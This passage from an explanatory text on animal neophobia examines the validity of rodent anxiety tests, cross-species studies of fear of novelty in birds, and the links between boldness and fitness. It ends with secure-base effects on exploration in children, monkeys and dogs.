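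Researchers who use either test assume that exposed places frighten rodents, so an animal that spends more time in them must be less anxious. But on Montgomery's two-drive view, an animal may spend little time there because of weak curiosity rather than strong fear.

### How different mice get the same score

In this invented example, the percentage of time that a mouse spends on the open arms is 30, plus its curiosity and its search for an exit, minus its fear. The last column gives that percentage after a drug has halved the mouse's fear. The third mouse looks for an exit because it is frightened, so the drug halves its search as well.

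| Mouse | Fear | Curiosity | Search for an exit | Time on open arms | With the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and incurious | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30% | 32.5% |
| Frightened and curious | 25 | 25 | 0 | 30% | 42.5% |
| Frightened and trying to leave | 25 | 5 | 20 | 30% | 32.5% |

All three mice start with the same score, although two of them are five times as frightened as the first. The drug reduces fear by the same amount in both frightened mice, but the score of the one that was trying to leave hardly changes. An experimenter testing a group of mice like that one might conclude that the drug doesn't work.

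A mouse's overall activity also affects its scores. A mouse that enters arms 40 times, 12 of them open, makes four times as many open-arm entries as a mouse that enters 10 arms, 3 of them open. Using the percentage of entries that are into open arms removes this difference, since it is 30% for both. Counts of squares crossed or of entries into the centre of an open field have no such correction. The starting point matters too, because a mouse that freezes in the centre, where the experimenter put it, spends a long time there and so appears bold.

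Selective breeding suggests that time on the open arms of the plus maze may well reflect restlessness as well as low fear. *Connecting Anxiety and Genomic Copy Number Variation* describes lines of mice that researchers in Munich bred for high and low anxiety, choosing the parents by their performance on the maze. *Co-segregation of hyperactivity, active coping styles, and cognitive dysfunction in mice selectively* reports that the low-anxiety mice also became hyperactive. In a dimly lit arena with 16 holes in the floor, they poked their noses into fewer holes than ordinary or high-anxiety mice did, so they were apparently not more curious about everything. The groups had only five or ten mice each, however, and genes for activity could have spread in the line by chance rather than through the selection.

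### What drugs do to the scores

The main argument for the plus maze is that it responds to drugs as a measure of anxiety should. Lister (1987), in *The use of a plus-maze to measure anxiety in the mouse*, found that chlordiazepoxide, pentobarbital and alcohol, which reduce anxiety, increased the share of time that mice spent on the open arms. Caffeine and two other drugs that increase anxiety reduced that share. Amphetamine, a stimulant, had no effect on the anxiety scores, which suggests that the scores did not simply reflect how active the mice were. Imipramine, which doctors have used to treat panic, also had no effect, but people usually have to take it for weeks before it helps, so a single dose may be a poor test.

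Rosso, Wirz and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, reviewed 814 studies of 25 anti-anxiety drugs and found that only two of 17 common measures reliably detected the drugs' effects. *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety* (2024), a review of one class of antidepressants, warns of a high risk of bias in the animal studies and of unpublished negative results. The published record may therefore make the tests look better than they are.

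In the studies that Rosso and colleagues collected, mice given diazepam (Valium), a benzodiazepine like chlordiazepoxide, crossed more squares of the open field in 85 comparisons and fewer in 66. The results are mixed even though diazepam should give the clearest ones, since researchers often use it as the standard for comparing new drugs. Differences in dose could produce either result, because low doses relieve anxiety and high doses sedate, but the doses in these studies were similar.

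In *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024) then checked what the researchers had predicted. They combined the open field results with those from the hole-board, a floor with holes that the animal can dip its head into. In 153 of the 241 comparisons, the researchers made no clear prediction. The table shows the other 88.

| Result with diazepam | Described as a standard anti-anxiety drug | Described as a standard sedative |
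|---|---|---|
| Activity rose | 42 | 4 |
| Activity fell | 7 | 35 |

If the researchers had chosen their descriptions before they saw the results, the two should have been unrelated. One possible explanation is that some researchers left unexpected results unpublished. The other is HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known". Rosso and colleagues estimate that about 80% of researchers who made a clear prediction about squares crossed did so after seeing the results. The estimate falls to 72% if 30% of researchers with unwelcome results never published them. These percentages depend on a simple model of how researchers behave, but the pattern in the table is hard to explain innocently. None of the 206 papers described diazepam's effects in these tests as unexpected.

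Large experiments don't settle the matter. *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice*, a 2021 study of 234 mice, found that no dose increased exploration of the open arms, and that the highest, 2 mg per kilogram, impaired movement. However, *Individual differences in the effects of midazolam on anxiety-like behavior, learning, reward*, a 2023 study of another benzodiazepine, reports that doses of 1 and 2 mg per kilogram increased time on the open arms, while doses of 2 and 5 mg made the mice immobile for longer. Since 2 mg did both, a dose that seems to relieve anxiety is close to one that makes a mouse too drowsy to explore.

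### Second visits, other tests and other laboratories

Lister also found that chlordiazepoxide had less effect on mice that had been on the maze once before without any drug. Researchers call this one-trial tolerance, though it came from experience of the maze rather than the drug, which the mice had never taken. Perhaps they had already learned that the open arms led nowhere, and had little curiosity left for the drug to release. If so, the first visit measures a conflict over whether to explore a new place, and the second measures something closer to a settled preference for walls.

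Rats' behaviour on the open arms of the elevated plus maze changes between their first and second visits but not afterwards, so in *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats*, the experimenters put every rat on the maze twice before the experiment began. Experimenters can also use another apparatus. Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent with Repeated*, tested mice five times and found them more consistent on the elevated zero maze, a ring with open and enclosed sections. In *Anxiolytic-like Effects of the Positive GABAB Receptor Modulator GS39783 Correlate with Mice's*, the average time that mice spent in the bright half of a light–dark box did not change with repeated testing.

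Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025) note in *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety* that scores on the common anxiety tests do not correlate with one another, though they should if the tests all measured the same lasting anxiety. They argue that a single test mainly reflects the animal's temporary state, which depends heavily on the conditions of the experiment. Another possibility is that rodents have no general anxiety, only separate fears of heights, bright light and open ground.

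The laboratory itself affects the results. Crabbe and colleagues (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested several inbred strains of mice at the same time in three laboratories, using the same apparatus and procedures. To match conditions, the University at Albany's *Protocol for Elevated Plus Maze* even required that if a blank wall faced one closed arm, a similar wall had to face a neighbouring open arm. The strains differed markedly in all six behaviours studied, but average behaviour still varied between laboratories, and in some tests the size of the strain differences did too. *Toward a Mouse Neuroethology in the Laboratory Environment* summarises later work by Wahlsten and colleagues, in which strain differences depended on the laboratory for the plus maze but not for general activity.

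The direction of a difference between strains can even depend on the laboratory. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011) compared two common strains in five European laboratories. In Giessen, DBA/2 mice explored a new object for much longer than C57BL/6 mice, but in Zürich they explored it for less time. A researcher could therefore have called DBA/2 the more curious strain in Giessen and the more neophobic one in Zürich. Such reversals were uncommon, and for most measures the laboratory affected only the size of the difference.

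The tests are still useful. They are cheap and quick, and the animals need no training. If a researcher assigns mice at random to a drug or a placebo and only the drugged mice venture onto the open arms, the drug has changed something. But it is doubtful whether it changed the animals' anxiety, or whether another laboratory would get the same result.

### Fear of an object or attraction to a wall

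Researchers also study neophobia by putting an object in the open field. In a walled arena, however, a rat that stays near the wall automatically keeps away from an object in the middle. Ennaceur, Michalikova and Chazot (2009), in *Do rats really express neophobia towards novel objects?*, removed this difficulty by comparing a walled field with an elevated platform that had no walls. They divided each into nine squares and, in some sessions, put an object in the central one.

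Where there were no walls, rats new to the place did not avoid the object. They often entered the area around it, and spent more time there than in empty areas. After two sessions in an empty field or on an empty platform, rats approached a new object sooner, more often and for longer. In another experiment, the objects were in corners, where a rat could be near an object without giving up any shelter the corner offered. Rats spent more time in those corners than in the empty ones, and Ennaceur and colleagues concluded that rats do not avoid new objects.

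The experiment is good evidence that attraction to walls can look like fear of objects, but it suggests only that these rats did not avoid new objects when everything around them was new or nearly so. Wallace and Barnett found real delays in wild rats when an object appeared in a familiar, empty place. On a bare platform, an object may also attract a rat because it is the only thing to hide beside.

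The same experiments show that the choice of measure matters. By the fifth session, the rats' responses to new and familiar objects differed only in how they touched them, not in how many squares they crossed.

### Letting the animal decide when to enter

Both standard tests force the animal into the apparatus, so some of its activity may be an attempt to escape, as Welker concluded about his confined rats. One solution is to connect the arena to the animal's home and leave the door open.

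Fonio, Benjamini and Golani (2009), in *Freedom of movement and the stability of its unfolding in free exploration*, let mice enter an arena from home and go back whenever they liked. The mice explored in round trips, which gradually became longer and more varied. Wexler, Benjamini and Golani (2018), in *Vertical exploration and dimensional modularity in mice*, added wire mesh to the arena wall. The mice first used the doorway as a reference point and worked their way round the edge of the floor. From this path they later made trips towards the centre and up the mesh, and their first climbs were short and straight.

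This order suggests that time near the wall may be an early stage of exploration rather than a sign of anxiety. Suppose two mice go through the same stages, but one first crosses the centre after four minutes and the other after seven. In a five-minute test, the second mouse would have a centre time of zero, and a researcher might call it anxious when it was only slower.

Free exploration takes longer, and a mouse that never leaves home shows little except that it is reluctant to leave, which could again reflect strong fear or weak curiosity. But the experimenter knows that a mouse in the arena went there by choice.

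### Combining scores and tracking posture

Varga and colleagues propose to repeat the tests and combine the results into summary measures. The advantage is partly arithmetical. If any two single scores from the same animals have a correlation of *r*, two averages of *k* such scores should have a correlation of

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With an *r* of 0.3, averaging three scores raises the correlation to 0.56, and averaging nine raises it to 0.79, because accidents such as a noise in the corridor tend to cancel out. If *r* is zero, averaging doesn't help. The average mainly reflects what the scores have in common, so if that is activity, it will be a good measure of activity.

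Combining different kinds of test can help separate the causes. Lister put the same undrugged mice through the hole-board and the plus maze and looked for groups of scores that rose and fell together. He found three, which he interpreted as anxiety, directed exploration and locomotion. The order of the tests affects the results, though. Mice tested in the plus maze straight after the hole-board entered more arms and spent a larger share of their time on the open ones.

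A mouse's posture can provide information that its location doesn't, as it did for the mice that approached a new toy with their tails behind them. In the 2021 diazepam study, the drug reduced the time mice spent stretching forward to investigate but did not increase their time on the open arms. The mice may have felt less need to assess the danger, or they may have been drowsy.

Software now makes such measurements much easier. In *The Optically Guided and Pre-assembled Implantation Cranial Window Reveals Cortical Spatial Representations*, a machine-learning program extracted the posture and movements of mice from video of a 15-minute open field test. The researchers still described entries into the centre as "anxiety-related", and counting entries more accurately does not strengthen the evidence for that interpretation. Differences in posture between strains also vary by laboratory. In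 the 2011 comparison, DBA/2 mice stretched more than C57BL/6 mice on the zero maze in Giessen, less in Munich, and about as much in the other three laboratories.

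## Why species and individuals differ in their fear of novelty

Two strains of mice can reverse their ranking on a novelty test when the laboratory changes, so a difference between two species may only reflect who tested them. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by giving much the same test to birds around the world. Their collaboration, ManyBirds, involved 129 researchers in 24 countries. They wanted to test three ideas about why some species fear new things more than others.

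### Three ideas about species

The Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis comes from Russell Greenberg's work on warblers and sparrows in the 1980s. A bird that avoids new things rarely discovers new foods or nesting places, so it remains a specialist, while a less fearful bird tries more things and becomes a generalist. Specialists should therefore be more neophobic. Specialization could also cause neophobia, because a specialist meets little variety and has little to gain from new things.

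According to the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis, animals become more cautious as their surroundings become more dangerous. Miller and colleagues apply this to migratory birds, which pass through many places without staying long enough to learn what is safe there.

Life-history theory concerns how animals divide their effort between breeding now and surviving to breed later. Species that live long and breed slowly lose more by dying young, so they should be more cautious. In the earlier example of a rat with a new grain, doubling the value of the rest of the rat's life would lower the highest acceptable chance of death from 2.9% to about 1.5%.

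The three hypotheses are hard to separate. Large birds have fewer predators, so the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis predicts that they will be less neophobic. But they also tend to live longer, so life-history theory predicts the opposite. Both theories predict that domesticated birds will be less neophobic than wild ones.

### A test of 136 species

The ManyBirds researchers tested 1,439 birds from 136 species in 25 taxonomic orders. They offered each bird a familiar food, once alone and once with a new object 10 or 20 centimetres away, and timed how long the bird took to touch the food. They made the objects from several materials in blue, yellow, green and red, and scaled them to between a third and half the bird's size. None had parts that looked like eyes, since these might have made the objects resemble a predator.

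Birds generally took longer to touch the food when an object was beside it. Miller and colleagues analysed this delay in two ways. In one analysis, they used difference scores, so a bird that touched the food after 20 seconds without the object and 200 seconds with it scored 180. In the other, they used the raw times from both conditions to test whether the object's effect depended on the species' way of life. The table gives the estimated change in the extra delay, in seconds, with 95% intervals.

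| Comparison | Predicted change | Difference scores | Raw times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra type of food in the diet | shorter | −62 (−109 to −13) | −30 (−44 to −15) |
| Non-migratory instead of migratory | shorter | −136 (−275 to −6) | −45 (−96 to 5) |
| Each extra type of habitat used | shorter | −4 (−42 to 39) | +12 (1 to 26) |
| Each step towards a simpler habitat | longer | +58 (−42 to 162) | +41 (9 to 76) |
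| Thrives around people instead of avoiding them | shorter | +97 (−12 to 211) | −27 (−73 to 20) |
| Heavier body (logarithmic scale) | disputed | −5 (−67 to 51) | +9 (−2 to 19) |
| Domesticated instead of wild | shorter | +12 (−207 to 231) | +125 (79 to 171) |

The effect of diet is the most convincing because it is clear in both analyses. On the difference scores, a species that eats one type of food would wait about 250 seconds longer than one that eats five types. On the raw times, the gap would be about half as large. Both results held when the researchers left out seven domesticated lineages.

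The evidence on migration is weaker. The interval for the difference scores almost reaches zero, and the interval for the raw times includes it. Non-migratory birds also touched the food about 104 seconds sooner when there was no object, so some of the migrants' slowness was unrelated to novelty. Miller and colleagues studied eight ecological factors. If none mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. However, earlier comparisons of warblers and of New World blackbirds also found that migrants were more neophobic than residents.

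Miller and colleagues write that, in the raw times, species that use fewer habitats were more neophobic and domesticated birds were less so. But the published coefficients seem to have the opposite signs, as the table shows, perhaps because the researchers reversed the coding of these factors and the labels do not show it. Neither effect appears in the difference scores, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

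Body size had no detectable effect. It may not matter, or larger species may have both fewer predators and more to lose, with the two effects cancelling out. Territorial behaviour also had no clear effect in the full sample. In the raw times of non-domesticated birds alone, however, species that defend territories all year were more neophobic than those that defend them for only part of the year.

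Species that live successfully around people were not clearly less neophobic either, although they made up 63% of the sample. This counts against the idea that birds can colonise cities only if they start out with little fear of new things. Individual birds may still lose their fear once they live there. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which common mynas in cities were less wary of new food than those in the countryside.

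About 90% of the birds lived in zoos or laboratories. Most captive birds have had little experience of predators or poisonous food, so a difference between species that persists in captivity may well be partly inherited. But some species find captivity more stressful than others. Fruit-eating birds may also be used to bright colours, which would make the same object less strange to them.

### Generalists that are afraid of new things

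Brown rats are a problem for the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis. They eat almost anything, yet many wild rats avoid new objects for days and eat only small amounts of new food. ManyBirds may have found similar cases among birds. Only three of its species, the red-crowned crane, the greater rhea and the European starling, ate six or seven types of food, and two of them were highly neophobic. Three species are too few to show that the trend reverses in extreme generalists, but the evidence for the trend comes almost entirely from the other 133 species.

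Separate drives for curiosity and fear could explain the rats' behavior. In Greenberg and Mettke-Hofmann's two-drive account, danger can increase neophobia, while the usefulness of new resources increases neophilia.

| | New resources are rarely useful | New resources are often useful |
|---|---|---|
| Little danger | little fear and little curiosity | little fear and strong curiosity |
| Great danger | strong fear and little curiosity | strong fear and strong curiosity |

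A city rat can live on many foods, so it gains from investigating new ones, but some are poisoned. It should therefore be both curious and fearful, approaching new foods often but carefully. A specialist in a similarly dangerous place would be just as fearful but have less reason to overcome its fear.

Differences within a species support this explanation. The heavier culling in parks might explain why the rats from a Tokyo park avoided new objects and those from the market did not. Diet breadth cannot explain this difference.

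However, the two-drive account can explain either neophobia or its absence in a generalist, by assuming that the animal's surroundings are dangerous or safe. To test the account, researchers would have to measure the danger separately, for example by recording how many animals die from poison, and measure curiosity with a neophilia test that offers no food. ManyBirds put food beside every object, so a generalist could have approached sooner because it was less afraid or because it was more curious.

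### Parrots, and fish that live with predators

The kind of food may matter as well as the variety. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 61 parrot species, in which species that ate more insects were more neophobic and species that ate more leaves were less so. Neither result follows directly from the number of foods in the diet. Danger might explain the result for insects, since some of them sting or taste foul, but it less easily explains the result for leaves, since many of them are poisonous.

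The best support for the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis outside birds comes from fish and amphibians, which are more neophobic where there are many predators, according to Miller and colleagues. This could be a sensible response to not knowing what every predator looks or smells like. Suppose a fish loses 10 units of food by fleeing from an unfamiliar smell, and the equivalent of 200 units on average by ignoring a predator. It should flee if the chance that the smell comes from a predator is above 5%. So it should keep feeding if one unfamiliar smell in a hundred comes from a predator, but if one in five does, it should flee from all of them, including the harmless ones.

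A fish could inherit this caution or acquire it. Szabo and Ringler point out that the level of risk can affect neophobia through both a species' evolution and an individual's experience, and they expect neophobia to be fairly flexible. Researchers could separate the two causes by raising the offspring of fish from dangerous and safe streams in identical tanks and exposing half of each group to signs of predators. If the difference is inherited, the offspring from dangerous streams should be warier even without that exposure.

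### Bold and shy individuals

Members of the same species differ too. In 1994, Wilson and colleagues described these differences as an axis from shyness to boldness. A bold animal readily takes risks, such as approaching a predator, entering a trap or feeding near a strange object, while a shy one holds back. These labels describe the animal, and not just its mood that day, only if the difference lasts.

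Biologists measure how lasting it is with repeatability:

*R* = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals).

If sparrows' average delays have a variance of 300 among individuals, and each sparrow's delays have a variance of 300 around its own average, then *R* is 0.5. It would be 0 if the birds differed only by chance from one test to the next, and 1 if the birds differed from each other but each took the same time in every test. Repeatability usually sets an upper limit on heritability, the share of the variation due to genes. A bird could also behave consistently because of something that happened to it as a chick.

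The ManyBirds researchers repeated the test up to three times, about two weeks apart. They report an *R* of 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) for the delay beside a new object and 0.43 for the delay with food alone, and describe both as consistency within species. They also report an *R* of 0.50 for differences between species in the object test. The 0.52 probably includes some of the differences between species, such as those between a penguin and a finch, because separate shares of 52% and 50% would add up to more than the total variation.

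Some of this consistency reflects how quickly each bird feeds in general. In models that allowed for diet, migration and the other factors, *R* was 0.61 for feeding beside an object, 0.48 for feeding with no object present and only 0.27 for the difference between the two. A bird that is always slow to eat will be slow beside an object even if the object doesn't frighten it. The 0.27 may be too low, however, because a difference score contains the random errors of two measurements.

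Szabo and Ringler's geckos were much less consistent, with an *R* of 0.10 for new food and 0.19 for new objects. The researchers compare these values with averages from two meta-analyses, 0.47 for tests with new objects and 0.37 for behaviour in general. They suggest that flexibility may help tokay geckos, which are successful invaders, to settle in new places.

### Is boldness one trait?

Researchers use the word "boldness" for many reactions. *Fitness consequences of personality*, a meta-analysis by Smith and Blumstein (2008), counts responses to people, confinement, new objects and predators as boldness, along with how easily an animal enters a trap. It counts movement in a new place as exploration. An animal that enters a trap might be bold, hungry or unfamiliar with traps.

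If all these tests measure one trait, an animal that is bold in one should be bold in the others. The house sparrows in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* had to feed beside new objects in their home cage and, in a different week, from a familiar dish in a new cage. Each bird was fairly consistent within each kind of test (*R* = 0.62 for objects and 0.67 for the new cage). Across birds, the correlation between average feeding delays in the two kinds of test was 0.33, which was not statistically significant.

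With only 26 sparrows, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.64. But because the birds were consistent, random variation between trials would have reduced the correlation only to about 0.8 if both tests had measured exactly the same trait, or perhaps a little lower if the birds' condition changed between the weeks. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a single trait, but it cannot rule out two traits that tend to occur together.

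The new cage may not have tested the same thing in every bird. Some sparrows went in and fed at once, while others never touched the food after going in. The second group may have been exploring or looking for a way out.

In the geckos, the delay before attacking new prey was correlated with the delay before entering a new space (0.57), but neither was correlated with how long they hesitated beside new objects. The object test may not have measured fear of novelty, because the geckos hesitated just as much beside a plastic leaf that had been in their enclosures for five days. The leaf moved when the experimenter held it out in forceps, and a familiar object that suddenly moves may be alarming.

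"Boldness" therefore covers several tendencies, and a result for one may not apply to the others. Even in a single test, two animals may be equally bold for different reasons. The mice, for example, could be either more optimistic or less averse to risk.

### Do bold animals breed more and die sooner?

A common explanation for why bold animals have not replaced shy ones is that bold animals breed faster but die younger. Suppose a bold bird raises three chicks a year and has a 50% chance of surviving to the next year, while a shy bird raises two and has a 67% chance. The bold bird breeds for two years on average and the shy one for three, so both raise six chicks.

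Smith and Blumstein looked for evidence of this trade-off in 31 publications on boldness, exploration and aggression. Bolder animals had slightly higher reproductive success, with a correlation of 0.10 across ten studies, and survived slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.11 across five. Boldness accounted for only about 1% of the variation in either.

The evidence on breeding comes mainly from farm and zoo animals, including pigs, mink and cheetahs; the correlation in cheetahs was 0.61. The only two studies of wild animals, one of female bighorn sheep and one of female guanacos, found no overall effect. Smith and Blumstein think boldness may matter more for males, but their evidence comes from 42 zoo rhinoceroses and cheetahs. In captivity, animals that are calm around people may simply breed better.

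The result for survival depends on a few studies that disagree.

| Animals | Measure of boldness | Number of animals | Correlation with survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young swift foxes | response to a new object | 16 | −0.62 |
| Female bighorn sheep | ease of trapping and response to handling | 57 | +0.14 |
| Young pumpkinseed sunfish | ease of trapping | 65 | −0.29 |
| Guppies (Dugatkin, 1992) | response to a predator | 60 | −0.32 |
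| Guppies (Godin and Davis, 1995) | response to a predator | 24 | +0.61 |

The last two are the guppy experiments that seemed to conflict about predator inspection, and averaging their results does not resolve the conflict. Smith and Blumstein also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. In a two-tailed test, the overall result for survival would have a *p*-value of about 0.09.

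A later and larger meta-analysis, *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (2020), did not find this survival cost. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä combined 125 correlations from 24 species, calculating most of the correlations from the original data. Overall, the correlation between risky behaviour and survival was 0.07, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.20. In the wild it was 0.16 (0.02 to 0.31), so animals that took more risks tended to live slightly longer. In the laboratory there was no clear relationship.

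Moiron and colleagues wanted to compare survival with each animal's lasting tendency, and not with how it happened to behave on one day. Because an animal survives or dies only once, their formula for this is simple:

correlation with lasting tendency = correlation with a single test / √*R*.

With an *R* of 0.37, Smith and Blumstein's −0.11 would become −0.18. Moiron and colleagues say the two meta-analyses cannot be compared because of this difference in method. But the correction strengthens a correlation without changing its sign, so it cannot explain why an effect that was harmful in one meta-analysis was absent, or even beneficial, in the other.

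The definition of risky behaviour probably explains more of the difference. Moiron and colleagues counted exploration, activity and aggression as risky, as well as boldness. Smith and Blumstein analysed these traits separately and found that survival was positively correlated with exploration (0.23) and, though not significantly, with aggression (0.10). Weighted by the number of animals, their results for boldness, exploration and aggression average about 0.02, close to Moiron and colleagues' figure. The two meta-analyses may therefore differ more in which behaviours they count as risky than in their findings on survival.

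Studies of single species since then have not found a consistent trade-off. In *Fitness, risk taking, and spatial behavior covary with boldness*, bold male voles took more risks and fathered more offspring, but boldness did not explain survival. *Boldness suppresses hoarding behavior in food hoarding season and reduces over‐wintering survival* found that shy captive Mongolian gerbils stored more food and survived the winter better, but that boldness was not correlated with reproduction. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, found that how soon wild birds resumed feeding after a disturbance did not predict whether they survived the year. They suggest that several effects on survival may largely cancel out.

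Moiron and colleagues think risk-takers in the wild may live longer because they get more or better food. As with the guppies that inspect predators, animals in good condition may also be more willing to take risks. The trade-off could then exist for every individual without showing up in a comparison between individuals. For example, suppose taking risks lowers any vole's chance of surviving the winter by ten percentage points. If a strong vole would otherwise have a 70% chance and a weak one 40%, and only the strong one takes risks, the risk-taker still has the better chance, 60% against 40%. To find out whether taking risks lowers survival, researchers would have to change some animals' willingness to take them, for example by giving them extra food, instead of only observing which animals are bold.

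Timidity may also harm animals in ways that involve no predator. Smith and Blumstein include a study of 28 laboratory rats in which those that feared novelty as infants died earlier. The study's title mentions corticosterone, a hormone that rats release under stress, so the rats' reactions to stress may have contributed to their earlier deaths.

### How changing conditions can preserve both types

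Bold and shy animals can also coexist if each does better at different times. Smith and Blumstein report that the effects of personality on survival and breeding change with predation in bighorn sheep and with food supply in great tits. Dingemanse and colleagues' 2004 study of great tits measured how the birds explored an unfamiliar place. In their meta-analysis, Smith and Blumstein estimate a correlation of only 0.03 between exploration and survival, but they did not allow for differences between years. The average could be near zero because exploration improves survival in some years and reduces it in others.

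*The influence of spatiotemporal conditions and personality on survival in reintroductions* reports that the link between exploration and survival reversed between two releases of European mink on Estonian islands. More exploratory mink survived less time after the 2012 release but longer after the 2013 release, while bolder mink survived longer overall. The sample was only 19 mink. The two releases were also on different islands, so either the year or the place could explain the reversal.

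Alternating safe and dangerous years do not always preserve both types. Suppose bold animals double in number in a safe year and halve in a dangerous one, while the number of shy animals stays the same. If there are 100 of each at first, there will be 200 bold animals after a safe year and 100 again after a dangerous one. The two types remain balanced only if safe and dangerous years are equally common. If dangerous years are more common, the bold animals eventually disappear, though this may take a long time.

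The mix of bold and shy animals is more stable if the rarer type has an advantage. Suppose that bold animals feed in an exposed place where food is plentiful but limited. Each gets 6 − 4*q* units of food, where *q* is the share of animals that are bold. Shy animals feed under cover and always get 4 units. The bold type spreads when 20% of animals are bold, because each bold animal gets 5.2 units, but declines at 80%, when each gets only 2.8. The population settles at 50% bold, where both types get 4 units, and returns there after a bad year changes the mix. Differences between places can also help maintain both types if bold animals do better in one valley and shy ones in the next, and some animals move between the two.

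These explanations work over many generations only if boldness is partly inherited. Smith and Blumstein (2013) report low to moderate heritability for personality traits in several species, and say that changing selection helps maintain the genetic differences. If so, animals in a constantly safe environment should lose some of their caution. In an example from their earlier paper, oldfield mice were less likely to hide after seeing a model predator the more generations their population had spent in captivity.

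## How a safe place or companion permits exploration

Safe surroundings may reduce a population's caution over generations, but safety can also change an individual's behavior within minutes. A one-year-old may inspect a new toy while her mother sits nearby, then lose interest when her mother leaves the room, even though the toy is no newer or more dangerous than before.

John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, proposed that young children have a behavioural system that keeps them close to whoever looks after them. According to Ainsworth, Blehar and colleagues in *Patterns of Attachment* (first published in 1978), he thought its function was to protect children, originally from predators. When the distance between child and mother exceeds a limit, the child goes to her or cries for her. Alarm, illness or pain makes the limit smaller. Suppose a child on a quiet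 beach tolerates a distance of 20 metres and is 12 metres from her mother, looking at a crab. If a large dog appears and the limit falls to 2 metres, the child should run back at least 10 metres. If she is very frightened, only being held will calm her.

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, described the caregiver as a secure base that the child leaves to explore and then returns to. *From security to attachment* (van Rosmalen, 2015) traces this idea partly to Ainsworth's teacher William Blatz, who held that children explore comfortably when they are sure of their parents. In 1954 and 1955, Ainsworth observed 26 mothers and their children at home in Uganda. Some of the infants who seemed most firmly attached protested little when their mothers left, but readily used them as a base for exploring. She considered children insecure if they clung to their mothers and refused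 to leave them.

In *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds* (1969), Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton describe a balance between exploration and attachment. New, complex or changing things encourage exploration unless they are strange or sudden enough to cause alarm. This resembles Montgomery's two drives, but in their account fear also draws the child towards someone who can reduce it, and the child can then return to exploring.

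### Eight episodes in an unfamiliar room

Ainsworth and her assistant Barbara Wittig reportedly took about twenty minutes to think up the Strange Situation, the standard test of this balance. The infant starts on a clear patch of floor about 2.7 metres square, with toys at one end and chairs for the mother and a stranger towards the other. Most episodes last three minutes.

| Episode | Who is with the infant | What happens to exploration, or what the episode tests |
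|---|---|---|
| 1 | mother | introduction to the room |
| 2 | mother, who does not join in | conditions should encourage the most exploration |
| 3 | mother and stranger | the stranger sits quietly, talks to the mother, then offers a toy, which adds some stress |
| 4 | stranger | can the infant keep playing without the mother? |
| 5 | mother | the infant may seek her first, and she then encourages play |
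| 6 | nobody | how does the infant respond to being alone? |
| 7 | stranger | can a stranger comfort the infant or restore play? |
| 8 | mother | how does the infant greet her? |

In *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*, Ainsworth and Bell (1970) reported results for 56 white, middle-class American infants aged 49 to 51 weeks. The infants explored more when their mothers were present than when they were absent, and they cried and searched more during the separations.

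Every infant went through the episodes in the same order, so boredom with the toys or accumulated stress could have reduced exploration in the later episodes. Boredom alone does not explain why infants typically explore little until the caregiver returns. But comparing separate groups of children, with and without a caregiver, better isolates the effect of company.

### Arsenian's children and Harlow's monkeys

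Jean Arsenian had made this comparison in 1943. According to van Rosmalen, she studied 24 children aged 11 to 30 months who lived in a reformatory with their mothers. Sixteen entered a strange room alone. The other eight went in with their mother or, if she was unavailable, a substitute such as a nursery helper. The adult sat near the entrance and tried to show no reaction. Each child had ten or eleven five-minute trials, on alternate days.

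Arsenian scored each pattern of behaviour from −5 (least secure) to +5 (most secure) and weighted the score by how long the pattern lasted. For example, a child who spent 75% of a trial in a pattern worth −4 and 25% in one worth +2 would score −2.5. The children who entered alone spent most of the first four trials crying or making gestures such as sucking their thumbs and stamping their feet. The accompanied children played, moved around and talked more throughout.

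Children in both groups became more secure with repetition, and those who were alone eventually stopped crying. A familiar room can therefore partly replace a familiar person, much as Sheldon's rats came to prefer new objects once they knew the runway. The experiment was small, and the children had unusual lives. Some mothers looked after many other children in the nursery, while others worked elsewhere and saw their own child only at visiting times. Some of the adults were substitutes for the mother, so the result does not show that the companion has to be her.

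In his experiments, Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys with inanimate artificial mothers, including models covered in soft cloth, and put them in an unfamiliar room about 1.8 metres square that contained various objects. When the artificial mother was there, a monkey first rushed to it and clung. After a few sessions, the monkey began to leave it, handle an object and come back, then set out again. Without the artificial mother, the monkey crouched in one place and did not explore.

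### Dogs with a silent owner

Dogs can be tested as adults, and researchers can tell their owners how to behave. In *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs* (2013), Horn, Huber and Range gave 20 pet dogs unfamiliar toys that released food when worked with a paw or muzzle. Each dog had a five-minute trial with its owner out of the room, one with the owner sitting silently in opaque glasses, and one with the owner encouraging it. The order varied between dogs, and an experimenter stayed in the room throughout.

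The dogs worked at the toys for longer when their owners were present. Encouragement made no clear difference (*p* = 0.54), so the dogs did not seem to need instructions or praise. Horn and colleagues then tested 26 other dogs and added a trial in which a silent stranger took the owner's place. These dogs also worked longer with their owners than with only the experimenter, but the stranger did not significantly increase their time on the toys.

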